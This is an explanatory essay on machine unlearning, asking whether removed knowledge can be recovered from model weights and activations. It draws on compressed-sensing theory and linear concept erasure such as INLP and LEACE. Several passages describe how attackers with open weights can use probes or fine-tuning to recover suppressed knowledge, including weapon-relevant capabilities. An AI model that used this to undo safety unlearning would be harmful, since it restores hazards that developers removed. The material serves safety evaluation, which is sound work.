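# Recoverability as a test of whether unlearned knowledge is gone from a neural network

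## What is unlearning, and what could it mean for knowledge to be gone?

Machine unlearning means changing a trained model so that it loses chosen knowledge, or the influence of chosen training data, without the expense of training a new model. In *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) trace interest in it to around 2016, when the "right to be forgotten" in European data protection law raised the problem of personal records that models had already been trained on. Developers of large language models now also want to remove copyrighted text and knowledge that would help someone make a weapon. The material a model should lose is called the forget set, and the material it should keep is called the retain set.

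After unlearning, a model usually stops giving the answers in question. This is easy to check, but it is much harder to tell whether the knowledge is still in the model. Knowledge is suppressed if it no longer shows in the output but someone can still recover it from the model. It is removed if the model no longer contains the information, so nobody can recover it from the model.

### Weights, activations and features

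A neural network turns an input into an output through a series of multiplications and additions, with simple nonlinear steps in between. Its weights are the adjustable numbers in that series, and a large language model has billions of them. Training adjusts the weights in small steps to lower the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts its training data. Activations are the intermediate numbers the network computes for a particular input, so they change with every prompt while the weights stay fixed. Fine-tuning resumes training on a smaller, chosen dataset, and most unlearning methods are a kind of fine-tuning.

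Training spreads each fact over many weights, and each weight helps store many facts, so nobody can delete a fact from a model the way they would delete a row from a database. Bogen and colleagues make this point, as do Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026) in *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, a survey of the field.

The structure of activations is easier to describe. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as the language of a text or the presence of a dog's snout in a picture. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) treats each feature as a direction in the space of activations. When several features are present, the activations are the sum of their directions, each multiplied by the feature's strength. A space of *d* dimensions can contain at most *d* directions at right angles to one another, but a network can represent more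 than *d* features by letting their directions overlap, which is called superposition. The overlap causes interference, because an active feature also produces a weak signal for several others. If only a few features are active at a time, the interference stays small enough for a nonlinear step to filter out.

Elhage and colleagues demonstrated this in small networks trained on synthetic data, and they say it is very unclear how much carries over to real networks. The idea still matters for unlearning because a feature that shares its directions with others is hard to remove cleanly, and what remains may be enough for a good decoder to reconstruct it. Compressed sensing, the mathematics of recovering sparse signals from few measurements, gives conditions under which such reconstruction works.

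### How the main methods work

Ordinary training moves the weights in the direction that lowers the loss. Gradient ascent moves them the opposite way on the forget set, so that the model gives that text a lower and lower probability. *Knowledge Unlearning for Mitigating Privacy Risks in Language Models* (2022) proposed exactly this, the original training objective with its sign reversed. The loss can rise without limit, so the procedure has no natural stopping point, and the damage spreads. When Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, used gradient ascent to stop the language model GPT-2 Large from producing toxic text, the toxic share of its output fell from 4.8% to zero. Its perplexity on ordinary text, a measure of how poorly it predicts, went from 16.4 to more than ten billion. Gradient difference adds a counterweight:

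$$L = -L_{\text{forget}} + \alpha \, L_{\text{retain}}$$

Here α sets how much weight the retain set gets, and α = 0 gives plain gradient ascent. A common refinement, negative preference optimisation (NPO), moderates the ascent by comparing each probability with the one the original model gave. Shankar and colleagues observe that gradient ascent in all these methods moves the weights along a new path rather than reversing the original training, which can leave the underlying representations largely intact.

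Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) works on activations instead of output probabilities. *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (2024) gives its objective, which in simplified notation is

$$L = \mathbb{E}_{\text{forget}} \lVert h_\theta(x) - c\,u \rVert^2 + \alpha \, \mathbb{E}_{\text{retain}} \lVert h_\theta(x) - h_{\theta_0}(x) \rVert^2$$

where *h* stands for the activations at a chosen layer, *u* is a fixed random direction, *c* a scale, and θ₀ the original weights. The left-hand term drags the activations on forget-set text towards one meaningless point. The right-hand term holds all other activations where they were. Shkabrii, Plant and Pawelczyk (2026), in *Forget What Comes Next*, illustrate the effect with a model that should forget that a certain author's father was a florist and the mother a game developer. If the activations for both reach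 the same random vector, the later layers receive identical input for the two parents and must answer alike. The altered layers, though, still have to tell forget-set text from other text in order to scramble it.

*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced both RMU and the multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge that the field now uses. An early version of the method derived its direction by contrasting prompts that cast the model as a novice with prompts that cast it as an expert. That version cut the score of Zephyr-7B, an open model, on the biology questions from 65.5% to 29.3% (guessing gives 25%). The model's score on general knowledge fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%.

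Unlearning with negative task vectors requires no forgetting objective. Ilharco and colleagues first fine-tune the model to become better at the unwanted task. They subtract the original weights θ from the fine-tuned weights to get a task vector τ, then subtract a multiple of τ from the original weights: θ_new = θ − λτ, with λ chosen on held-out data. To reduce toxic text, they fine-tuned GPT-2 Large on toxic comments and applied this subtraction. The toxic share of its output fell from 4.8% to 0.8%, while perplexity rose only from 16.4 to 16.9.

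### Four meanings of "gone"

All of these results are about output. In the weakest sense of "gone", the model no longer produces the answer when someone asks for it.

A stricter meaning compares the unlearned model with a retrained control, a model trained from scratch without the forget set. Training is partly random, for instance in the order of the examples, so retraining can produce different models. In *Towards Reliable Forgetting*, Xue, Hu and colleagues (2025) therefore define exact unlearning as requiring the unlearned model to follow the same probability distribution as models trained only on the retained data. Approximate unlearning requires only closeness in either weights or behaviour.

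Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, look at the answer itself. Their example is the question whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. The true answer is 1948. Imagine a second world in which it was 1949 and the training data reflect that, and suppose that developers train and then unlearn a model in each world. If unlearning has removed the fact, the final weights must not differ predictably between the two worlds. They may differ through the randomness of training, but not because the answer did. Write *Y* for the answer, θ for the trained weights and *U* for the unlearning procedure. The condition is then

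$$I(U(\theta); Y) = 0$$

where *I* is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about the other. At zero, a reader of the weights alone can do no better than guess. Deeb and Roger restrict the definition to questions that are practically impossible to guess, since anyone who knows roughly what the organisation is can rule out a founding date a million years ago. The condition concerns what would have happened under a different answer, so nobody can read it off a single large model. Deeb and Roger therefore estimate it with an attack that fine-tunes on some of the unlearned facts and tests on others.

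Under the remaining meaning, knowledge is gone if no attacker of a specified kind can recover it. Shankar and colleagues classify attackers by their access to the model. A black-box attacker can send prompts and see outputs. A grey-box attacker also knows details such as the model's architecture and that it has undergone unlearning. A white-box attacker has the weights and can inspect every activation.

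### Where the meanings part

A model can still hold a fact that it no longer gives in its answers. In *Compared to What?*, Kaleem (2026) taught two small language models the birth cities of invented people, then unlearned some of those cities while keeping the lower layers frozen. Up to the frozen boundary, the activations are identical to those of the model that had learned the cities, so the facts are certain to still be there. Judged by their answers, the unlearned models were almost indistinguishable from a retrained control, with an AUROC of 0.52 to 0.55. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen score from one model is higher than one from the other, and 0.5 means no difference. Using probes, which are small predictors trained to read the city from the last layer's activations, raised the AUROC to between 0.81 and 0.89. Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Hidden, Not Deleted*,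 likewise recovered a silenced feature in a network small enough to trace.

Unlearning can also push the probability of the true answer far below what it would be in a model that never learned the fact. In the GPT-2 model, the retrained control gave the true city an average log-probability of −9.0, while the models with frozen layers averaged −46 and −28. Part of the drop is general damage, because NPO also lowered the probability of answers about people whom no model had learned about, but answers about the forgotten people fell further. If the extra drop falls mainly on the true city, unlearning would have left information about the fact, because someone could identify the city by its unusually low probability.

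Matching a retrained model does not guarantee that the knowledge is gone either. Retraining excludes the forget set, but the model can still learn the answer from hints in the retained data. In Deeb and Roger's terms, the retrained weights can carry as much information about *Y* as the retained data do, but no more. *Connecting the Dots* (2024) describes a language model that was fine-tuned only on distances between an unnamed city and known ones, and could then state that the city was Paris. Bogen and colleagues point to CommonCanvas, an image generator trained only on openly licensed pictures, which still draws a recognisable Mickey Mouse because people's holiday photographs include him.

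A model may still be able to deduce a fact it has unlearned. *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2024) calls unlearning superficial when the target fact still follows from facts that the model keeps, as when it loses the name of a child's father but retains the name of the mother and of her husband. *Scalable and Robust LLM Unlearning by Correcting Responses with Retrieved Exclusions* (2025) reports that even on TOFU, a standard benchmark of questions about fictitious authors, a control model that never saw the forgotten questions answers a considerable portion of them correctly, probably because the retained examples resemble them. An unlearned model that got all of those questions wrong would therefore be further from the control than one that got some right.

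Shankar and colleagues define "true forgetting" as equivalence to a retrained model and, as is common, treat it as a defence against every class of attacker. As the cases above illustrate, that follows only if the answer cannot be recovered from the retained data.

Information in the weights, finally, may be out of every practical reader's reach. An encrypted letter holds the same information as the plain one, yet it is useless without the key. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) makes this exact with a measure that depends on the reader. Let V be the set of prediction methods available to a reader. The usable information that *X* holds about *Y* is

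$$I_V(X \to Y) = H_V(Y) - H_V(Y \mid X)$$

that is, the uncertainty about *Y* that the best method in V has without *X*, less the uncertainty it has with *X*. Decrypting the letter raises this quantity, although it adds nothing to the information in the ordinary sense. As *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) notes, the measure becomes ordinary mutual information when V contains every possible function. Deeb and Roger's condition is thus the limiting case in which the reader has no limits.

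### Recoverability

A claim that knowledge is recoverable should therefore specify four things: what is recovered, from which part of the model, by what method, and with how much data and computing. One such claim is that a linear probe trained on other people's birth cities can recover a person's birth city from the last layer's activations. Another is that fine-tuning on half of the forgotten people can recover birth cities from the weights. Knowledge in the same model can be recoverable in one of these ways but not the other. Kaleem found such a difference for NPO and RMU on the larger of the two models, Qwen3-0.6B. Probes three-quarters of the way up the network barely separated the unlearned models from the control, at 0.54 for both methods. Fine-tuning separated them somewhat for NPO (0.58 to 0.61) and clearly for RMU (0.82).

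Which reader matters depends on who will have the model. Li and colleagues had closed models in mind, where the provider unlearns the knowledge before serving the model and can still monitor prompts and filter outputs. Once a developer releases the weights, anyone can probe the activations or fine-tune a copy as often as they like, and the developer cannot take the copies back. An attacker with the weights may then need very little effort to undo suppression that works well when users can reach the model only through an interface.

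When the concern is misuse, what might be recovered is usually a capability rather than a specific text. Someone who wants help with a pathogen does not need the exact text of a deleted paper, so matching a model retrained without that paper gives little assurance if the rest of the training data lets the model work out the same steps. Copyright complaints are often easier to resolve. Shankar and colleagues judge that if the complaint is about word-for-word reproduction, it is enough that the model does not output the text.

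Retraining a model without a person's data may satisfy someone who objects that a company used their records without consent, even if the new model can still guess things about them. It may not satisfy someone who fears exposure. Bogen and colleagues describe a retrained model that has never seen a person's file but has learned from many similar people. When a user types in the person's address and a few demographic details, the model correctly infers something about the person's health.

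## When can a sparse signal be recovered from too few measurements?

Anyone trying to read the features back from a layer in superposition has fewer numbers than unknowns. Write

$$y = Ax$$

where *x* lists the strengths of the *m* features, *y* is the vector of *d* activations, and *A* is the dictionary, the matrix whose *m* columns are the feature directions. Each activation is then one linear measurement of *x*. With *d* < *m* these equations have infinitely many solutions: if *x* fits, so does *x* + *h* for any *h* in the null space of *A*, the set of vectors with *Ah* = 0. Recovery becomes possible when the reader knows beforehand that *x* is sparse, with at most *k* nonzero entries.

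The mathematics developed in imaging, where *x* is a picture and *y* is what a scanner records. In *Robust Uncertainty Principles*, Candes, Romberg and Tao (2004) took a standard medical test image and kept only some of its frequencies, 512 samples along each of 22 radial lines. Setting the missing frequencies to zero gave a picture full of artefacts. They then chose, from all the pictures that matched the samples, the one with the smallest total change in brightness between neighbouring pixels, and it was identical to the original.

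### When only one sparse signal fits

Donoho and Elad (2003) gave the basic condition. Every signal with at most *k* nonzero entries is determined by its measurement if and only if the null space of *A* contains no nonzero vector with 2*k* or fewer nonzero entries. *Introduction to Compressed Sensing*, by Davenport, Duarte and colleagues, contains the full proof, which takes a few lines.

Suppose two different *k*-sparse signals *x* and *x′* give the same measurement. Then *A*(*x* − *x′*) = 0, so *x* − *x′* is in the null space of *A*. This difference is not zero, and it has at most 2*k* nonzero entries because each signal contributes at most *k*.

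Conversely, suppose the null space contains a nonzero *h* with at most 2*k* nonzero entries. Divide those entries into two groups of at most *k*. Let *x* equal *h* on the first group and zero elsewhere, and let *x′* equal −*h* on the second group and zero elsewhere. Then *h* = *x* − *x′*. Since *Ah* = 0, the two different *k*-sparse signals *x* and *x′* have the same measurement *y*, and no decoder can determine from *y* which signal produced it, whatever its computing power.

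In terms of feature directions, the condition is that any 2*k* columns of *A* are linearly independent. This requires *d* ≥ 2*k*, since *d* + 1 vectors in *d* dimensions are always dependent. Candes, Romberg and Tao proved that 2*k* measurements are also enough when the signal's length is a prime number and each measurement is the signal's component at one frequency. For example, the components at any 20 frequencies determine a signal of length 10,007 with ten nonzero entries. In principle, then, the number of candidates *m* hardly affects how many measurements are needed, but it does matter once the decoder has to be fast and tolerate noise.

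### Three directions in a plane

Take three unit vectors in a plane at 120° to one another:

$$a_1 = (1, 0), \quad a_2 = \left(-\tfrac12, \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right), \quad a_3 = \left(-\tfrac12, -\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right)$$

This is a dictionary with *m* = 3 and *d* = 2, and Elhage and colleagues saw the same arrangement emerge in their trained toy networks. The three vectors sum to zero, so the null space consists of the multiples of (1, 1, 1), which have three nonzero entries. For *k* = 1 the condition rules out only null-space vectors with one or two nonzero entries, so it holds. A reader who knows that a single feature is active can work out which one it is, along with its strength and sign.

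The condition fails for *k* = 2. The signal (1, 1, 0), with features 1 and 2 both on, gives the measurement (½, √3/2). The signal (0, 0, −1), in which only feature 3 is nonzero, gives the same measurement, so the activations don't contain the information needed to tell the two signals apart.

Knowing more about the signal can change this verdict. If features are never negative, (0, 0, −1) is impossible, and (1, 1, 0) becomes the only explanation with at most two active features. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that even then, all three features at equal strength add up to zero, the same measurement as no features at all.

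### Finding the sparse signal

Uniqueness gives no practical way of finding *x*. The obvious method is to try every set of *k* features and check whether it can produce *y*, but with *m* = 10,000 and *k* = 10 there are about 2.7 × 10³³ sets. The standard alternative is ℓ1 minimisation, also known as basis pursuit:

$$\min_x \sum_i |x_i| \quad \text{subject to} \quad Ax = y$$

This is a linear programme, a type of problem that ordinary software solves efficiently even when it is large.

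The triangle shows why minimising the sum of absolute values, called ℓ1 minimisation, favours sparse answers. Suppose only feature 1 is active, with strength 1. The signals that fit the measurement are (1 + *t*, *t*, *t*) for any number *t*. Their absolute values sum to |1 + *t*| + 2|*t*|, which is smallest at *t* = 0, the true signal. Minimising the sum of squares would give (⅔, −⅓, −⅓), which spreads one feature over three. But when two sparse signals give the same measurement, ℓ1 minimisation cannot recover both. If the true signal is (1, 1, 0), it returns (0, 0, −1), which fits the same measurement with a smaller sum of absolute values.

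By a general test from Candes, Romberg and Tao, ℓ1 minimisation recovers a signal if every nonzero vector in the null space has less than half of its total absolute weight on the signal's active entries. In the triangle, each position has a third of the weight of (1, 1, 1), so a signal with one active entry passes the test, but a signal with two fails because they have two thirds of the weight.

Checking the whole null space is laborious for a large dictionary, so people use simpler properties of *A*. The easiest to compute is the coherence μ, the largest overlap between any two directions, which for columns of unit length is the largest absolute inner product. Donoho and Elad showed that *k*-sparse signals are unique whenever

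$$k < \frac12\left(1 + \frac1\mu\right)$$

The inner products of any *p* columns form a matrix with ones on the diagonal and entries of absolute value at most μ elsewhere. If (*p* − 1)μ < 1, the diagonal entry in each row is larger than the sum of the absolute values of the others. This makes the matrix invertible, so the *p* columns are linearly independent. A dependent set therefore needs at least 1 + 1/μ columns, and a *k*-sparse solution is unique if 2*k* < 1 + 1/μ. In the triangle example, μ = ½, so the condition is *k* < 1.5, which is the correct limit.

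The coherence bound is pessimistic for larger dictionaries. When *m* is much larger than *d*, the Welch bound implies that μ is at least about 1/√*d*, so coherence can guarantee recovery of only about √*d*/2 active features. For *m* = 10,000 and *k* = 10, the coherence bound requires μ < 1/19, which is impossible with fewer than 349 dimensions.

A stronger property closes most of this gap. *A* has the restricted isometry property of order *s* if there is a number δ_s between 0 and 1 such that

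$$(1-\delta_s)\lVert x\rVert^2 \le \lVert Ax\rVert^2 \le (1+\delta_s)\lVert x\rVert^2$$

for every *s*-sparse *x*. Any small group of columns then behaves almost as if its members were at right angles. With *s* = 2*k*, the property applies to the difference between two *k*-sparse signals, so signals that are far apart stay far apart after measurement. If δ is small enough, ℓ1 minimisation recovers every *k*-sparse signal exactly.

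Random matrices have the property with overwhelming probability once

$$d = O\left(k \log\frac{m}{k}\right)$$

where *O* means "at most a constant times". Candes, Romberg and Tao (2005), in *Stable Signal Recovery from Incomplete and Inaccurate Measurements*, give this scaling for matrices of independent Gaussian numbers and for matrices of random signs. Davenport and colleagues prove that, apart from the constant, no matrix can have the property at order 2*k* with fewer rows. The logarithm reflects the number of ways to choose *k* active features out of *m*, since the measurements have to distinguish between all of them.

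In *Compressed Sensing*, Donoho reached a similar conclusion for signals that are only roughly sparse. About *k* log *m* fixed measurements allow a reconstruction comparable to one made by knowing the *k* largest coefficients. Choosing later measurements based on earlier ones barely improves the reconstruction. In *Near-Optimal Signal Recovery From Random Projections*, Candes and Tao (2006) use a linear programme to recover such signals from a small number of random measurements.

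The constants are moderate in practice. In the 2004 experiments on signals of a few hundred to a few thousand entries, ℓ1 minimisation succeeded more than 90% of the time with eight measurements per active entry, and more than half the time with four. It is hard to certify a particular matrix, because checking the restricted isometry property directly means examining every small set of columns. A designer can avoid this check by drawing *A* at random and relying on probability, but a trained network's dictionary is not drawn at random and is usually unknown.

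### What noise changes

Real measurements contain errors, and real signals have many small entries rather than exact zeros. Suppose *y* = *Ax* + *e*, where the noise *e* has length at most η. The 2005 paper relaxes the constraint to match, minimising Σ|*x_i*| over all signals whose measurements lie within η of *y*. If δ₃ₖ + 3δ₄ₖ < 2, the result *x̂* satisfies

$$\lVert \hat x - x\rVert \le C\eta$$

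with *C* ≈ 8.82 when δ₄ₖ = 1/5. For a signal that is only approximately sparse, the error bound gains a second term, proportional to the sum of the absolute values outside the *k* largest entries, divided by √*k*. Recovery therefore gets worse gradually as the assumptions fail. Nor could another method do fundamentally better: even someone who knew exactly which features were active, and had only to estimate their strengths, would be left with an error of about the size of the noise.

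In *Stable Recovery of Sparse Overcomplete Representations in the Presence of Noise* (2006), Donoho, Elad and Temlyakov instead proved stability by assuming low coherence (μ). They required *k* ≤ (1 + 1/μ)/4, half the coherence bound that guarantees uniqueness without noise.

Noise also limits every decoder. For any two *k*-sparse signals *x* and *z*, noise of length ‖*A*(*x* − *z*)‖/2 can move either *Ax* or *Az* to the point halfway between them. A decoder gives only one answer at that point, so it must miss at least one of the signals by at least half the distance between *x* and *z*. If *A* shrinks the difference between two sparse signals almost to nothing, a tiny amount of noise can hide it, even though exact measurements would still distinguish them. An edit to a network that weakens a feature without erasing it can have this effect.

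Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Concept Search*, suggest that overlap harms language models because the models themselves decode imperfectly. They estimated directions for individual concepts, such as a fact and the language of the question, and measured the angles between them. Models combined two concepts more reliably when the directions were nearly perpendicular, in questions that need two steps of recall and in factual questions across languages. This evidence is about how well a model's own later layers use its features, and an outside reader with a better decoder might recover features that the model confuses.

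### The price of a linear decoder

ℓ1 minimisation is nonlinear. It weighs all the candidate features against one another, so its estimate for one feature depends on which others it takes to be active. A linear decoder lacks that flexibility. It assigns each feature *i* a fixed vector *b_i* and estimates the feature's strength as

$$\hat x_i = b_i \cdot y = x_i\,(b_i\cdot a_i) + \sum_{j\neq i} x_j\,(b_i\cdot a_j)$$

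The product *b_i* · *a_i* should be close to 1. All the other products are interference.

Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store Under the Linear Representation Hypothesis?*, asked how wide a layer must be for one linear decoder to get every feature right to within a tolerance ε, on every *k*-sparse signal with entries between −1 and 1. They allow the designer to choose both the dictionary and the decoder. For a fixed tolerance, a width of order *k*² log *m* suffices, and a width of order

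$$\frac{k^2}{\log k}\,\log\frac{m}{k}$$

is necessary. Both grow almost with the square of the number of active features, whereas the width for ℓ1 minimisation grows only in proportion to that number.

The sufficient width comes from a construction in which *A* has random entries ±1/√*d* and the feature directions themselves serve as the decoder. If *d* is of order *k*² log *m*, then with high probability every pair of directions overlaps by less than ε/*k*. At most *k* features are active, so the interference on any estimate totals less than ε.

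The lower bound is harder to prove because the decoder vectors need not resemble the feature directions. Garg and colleagues show that a good linear decoder can exist even when all the feature directions point nearly the same way, provided that each decoder vector is almost perpendicular to the directions of the other features. Proving that some feature directions must overlap is therefore not enough to establish the bound, so they use the *m* × *m* table of products *b_i* · *a_j*. Its diagonal entries are close to 1, and its rank, the number of linearly independent rows, is at most *d*.

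A theorem of Noga Alon implies that a table with ones on the diagonal and only tiny entries elsewhere must have high rank. So if *d* is too small, some off-diagonal entry must exceed ε/*k*. The same holds for the smaller table of any sufficiently large group of features, so every such group contains an interfering pair. Suppose a graph has a point for each feature and a line between each interfering pair. Since every sufficiently large group of points contains a line, Turán's theorem implies that the graph must have many lines. With the group size set at *m*/(4*k* + 1), some feature *i* has a decoder vector that picks up more than ε/*k* from each of at least 2*k* other features.

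At least *k* of those 2*k* disturbances have the same sign. If exactly those *k* features are on and feature *i* is off, the decoder's estimate for feature *i* is more than ε from zero. This contradicts the requirement that the decoder be accurate on every sparse signal, so *d* cannot be that small.

For *m* = 10,000 and *k* = 10, leaving out all constants, *k* ln(*m*/*k*) is about 69, *k*² ln *m* is about 921, and the formula in the lower bound gives 300. These figures compare rates of growth, not actual widths. With the random construction's constants, a tolerance of 0.5 and a 99% chance of success, the linear decoder would need about 18,400 dimensions, more than the 10,000 needed to give each feature its own dimension. Superposition needs fewer dimensions when *m* is far larger, because for fixed *k* the required width grows only with the logarithm of *m*.

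Garg and colleagues also show that adding a bias and a ReLU, the function that replaces negative numbers with zero, does not change how the lower bound scales. Their argument applies to features that are either on or off. An increasing function preserves order, so if the decoder's output separates "on" from "off" after the function is applied, a threshold on the linear value would already have separated them. The large reduction in measurements comes from decoders such as ℓ1 minimisation, which estimate the features jointly.

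### Two features in one dimension

The result on ReLU may seem to conflict with an example that Shi and colleagues work out. Let two features *f*₁ and *f*₂ share a single dimension, pointing in opposite directions, so that the activation is

$$h = f_1 - f_2$$

Each feature is 1 with probability *p* and 0 otherwise, independently of the other. We measure success by *R*², the share of a feature's variance that an estimate explains. It is 1 for perfect recovery and 0 for always guessing the average.

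The variance of each feature is *p*(1 − *p*), and the variance of *h* is twice that. The covariance of *f*₁ with *h* is *p*(1 − *p*), so the best linear estimate of *f*₁ has

$$R^2 = \frac{[p(1-p)]^2}{p(1-p)\cdot 2p(1-p)} = \frac12$$

whatever the value of *p*. The estimate is *p* + *h*/2, so when *f*₂ is active alone it assigns *f*₁ a value near −½, although the feature is off. The linear decoder has no means of ignoring the negative half of the line.

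A ReLU does ignore it. Estimate *f*₁ as max(*h*, 0) and *f*₂ as max(−*h*, 0). Both estimates are exact unless the two features are on together, when *h* = 0 and the decoder reports both as off. That happens with probability *p*², so

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{p^2}{p(1-p)} = 1 - \frac{p}{1-p}$$

At *p* = 0.01 this is about 0.99. So another decoder may recover the signal almost perfectly even when a linear estimate explains only half the variance. Shi and colleagues warn against treating a low linear score as proof that a feature is absent.

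Part of the difference comes from how the example measures success. To tell only whether *f*₁ is on, one can check whether *h* exceeds ½. That rule is a linear decoder with a threshold, and it makes exactly the same mistakes as the ReLU. This agrees with the result of Garg and colleagues, so a linear classifier may find a feature whose strength a linear regression estimates badly.

The example also fails the uniqueness condition about as badly as possible. Its dictionary is the single row [1, −1], whose null space contains (1, 1), which has only two nonzero entries. If features could be negative, even one active feature would be ambiguous, since (1, 0) and (0, −1) give the same activation. The decoder scores 0.99 because the features are never negative and are rarely active at the same time.

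### All signals or most signals

The theorems on ℓ1 minimisation and the bounds of Garg and colleagues are worst-case guarantees that cover every *k*-sparse signal, including combinations that may never occur. The *R*² in the last example is an average that depends on how often each combination occurs. Two results can therefore give very different widths for the same *m* and *k* without contradicting each other.

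Vompa (2026), in *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition*, shows how much the linear decoder gains when it is allowed to fail occasionally. Fix a set of *k* active features, then draw all the feature directions at random, and use those directions as the decoder. Without noise, every estimate is within ε of the truth with probability at least 1 − δ if

$$d \ge \frac{2k}{\varepsilon^2}\,\ln\frac{2m}{\delta}$$

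The width now grows in proportion to *k* instead of *k*². Random directions overlap by about 1/√*d*, with positive and negative signs equally likely, so the interference from *k* active features largely cancels and comes to about √(*k*/*d*). In the worst case, all the contributions have the same sign and add up to about *k*/√*d*. With *m* = 10,000, *k* = 10, a tolerance of 0.5 and a 1% chance of failure, Vompa's formula gives about 1,160 dimensions, compared with 18,400 for all signals at once.

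Vompa also simulated random dictionaries with up to 4,096 features in 64 to 512 dimensions, with 40,000 trials at each setting. An approximation that treats the interference as Gaussian closely predicted the failure rate when failures were rare. Both the theorem and the simulations assume that directions are drawn at random, independently of how strongly the features are active. Training may well violate that assumption, since it can arrange directions according to which features tend to occur together.

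Vompa's result is that for any one set of active features, the linear decoder works with nearly all random dictionaries. It does not give a single dictionary that works for all sets, and a typical dictionary will have some sets on which the decoder fails.

Even the uniqueness condition has a milder version of this kind. For Fourier measurements, Candes, Romberg and Tao note that some pairs of *k*-sparse signals give the same measurements once *k* exceeds *d*/2. As long as *k* is below *d*, however, almost every *k*-sparse signal is still the only one that fits its measurements.

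Finding one decoder that works on the inputs where a feature matters is enough to show that the feature is recoverable, even if the decoder fails on other inputs. Showing that a feature is gone requires much more evidence, because a linear decoder's failure leaves nonlinear decoders untested, and a collision rules out recovery only for the signals that collide. In the triangle, no decoder can separate (1, 1, 0) from (0, 0, −1), but if only one feature is active, a decoder that uses this fact can still recover feature 1 exactly.

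## When does an erased feature survive among the features it overlaps?

An editor who wants a layer to stop carrying feature *i* can pass its activations through a linear map *P*. A reader then sees

$$y' = PAx + e$$

where *e* is noise. The edit replaces every feature direction *a_j* with *Pa_j*, so the reader faces the same recovery problem as before with a new dictionary, *PA*. Whether feature *i* survives depends on how much of its own column *P* leaves, and on how the edited columns overlap. All directions below have length 1 before the edit.

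### What the edit does to the feature's own column

The simplest case is *Pa_i* = 0. Then

$$y' = \sum_{j\neq i} x_j\,Pa_j + e$$

and *x_i* has dropped out. Two inputs that differ only in feature *i* now produce the same activations, so every decoder gives the same answer for both, however much computing it uses. If feature *i* is also statistically independent of the other features and of the noise, then *I*(*y′*; *x_i*) = 0, and nobody can do better than guess from how common the feature is.

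When features are correlated, a reader can infer an erased one from the others. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) considers a hospital that shares chest X-rays as activation vectors from an image model, so that others can train detectors for a collapsed lung. The hospital wants to hide whether the patient has a chest tube, which would reveal past treatment. In the paper's data, 88% of the images with a tube show a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of the rest, so the diagnosis alone predicts the tube with an AUROC of 0.886. No eraser can prevent this inference while the diagnosis stays readable.

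In practice the editor has only an estimate *v* of the feature's direction. Let *v* have length 1 and a cosine of 0.95 with *a_i*, and let *P* = *I* − *vv*ᵀ, the orthogonal projection that deletes *v*. Then

$$\lVert Pa_i\rVert = \sqrt{1 - 0.95^2} \approx 0.31$$

An error of 18 degrees therefore leaves about 31% of the column's length. The reader can divide by 0.31 to restore the old strength, which works perfectly without noise but makes any noise 3.2 times as large.

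Suppose a feature is on half the time with strength 1, ignoring all other features. If the noise along its direction is Gaussian with standard deviation 0.1, the best detector errs about three times in ten million before the edit and about 6% of the time after it. With a standard deviation of 0.5, the error rate rises from 16% to 38%, not far from the 50% expected from guessing. If the detector can average independent readings of the same feature, it needs about ten times as many to regain its old accuracy.

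An edit may also change only how later layers read *a_i*, in which case the activations lose nothing. Samanta and colleagues analyse a training objective that penalises one output for being large but still rewards it for being correct. In their setting, the best output for a feature of strength *t* is *t*/17, so multiplying the readout by 1/17 is enough to satisfy the objective. Scaling keeps the outputs in the same order, so the scaled-down output still detects the feature with the same AUROC as before, 0.853.

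The same reasoning applies to any invertible *P*. *When a Conceptor Complement Becomes Gain* (2026) examines a soft filter for language-model activations that shrinks some coordinates without deleting any. A linear score *w* · *y* on the old activations equals (*P*⁻ᵀ*w*) · *y′* on the new ones, apart from a constant, so refitting the readout can compensate for the filter. Noise again limits recovery, because undoing the filter enlarges any noise in the coordinates it shrank.

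### Linear concept erasure

Erasure methods have to find the direction from labelled examples. *Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar et al., 2020) introduced iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which trains a linear classifier to predict a property *z* from the activations, then projects the activations onto the null space of the classifier's weights so that it can no longer predict *z*. Other directions may still partly predict the property, so INLP repeats the process on the projected activations until no new classifier beats guessing the most common label. For a property with two values, each round removes one dimension.

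They tried this on word embeddings, vectors that represent words, using the 15,000 words most strongly associated with men or women. After 35 rounds, a linear classifier's accuracy at telling the two groups apart fell from 100% to 49.3%.

In *LEACE*, Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) showed that a single edit is enough to prevent linear predictors from recovering a feature *z*. They proved that no linear predictor of *z* has a lower expected loss than a constant guess, for any convex loss, if and only if the activations have the same mean for every value of *z*. Convex losses include squared error and cross-entropy, the usual training loss for classifiers.

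One half of the proof uses Jensen's inequality. For a convex loss, the average loss within a class is at least the loss of the average prediction. A linear predictor's average prediction for a class is its prediction at the class mean. If all the class means coincide, this prediction is the same for every class, so the predictor does no better than a constant. For the other half, if the means differ, tilting the predictor slightly along the difference lowers the cross-entropy.

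Equal means are equivalent to zero covariance between the activations and the label. Since Cov(*Py*, *z*) = *P* Cov(*y*, *z*), a linear map achieves this exactly when it sends the covariance Σ_yz to zero. Many maps do, and LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) is the one that changes the activations least in mean square:

$$r(y) = y - W^{+}\,\Pi\,W\,(y - \mathbb{E}[y])$$

*W* rescales the activations to have equal variance in every direction, Π projects them orthogonally onto the column space of *W*Σ_yz, and *W*⁺ undoes the rescaling.

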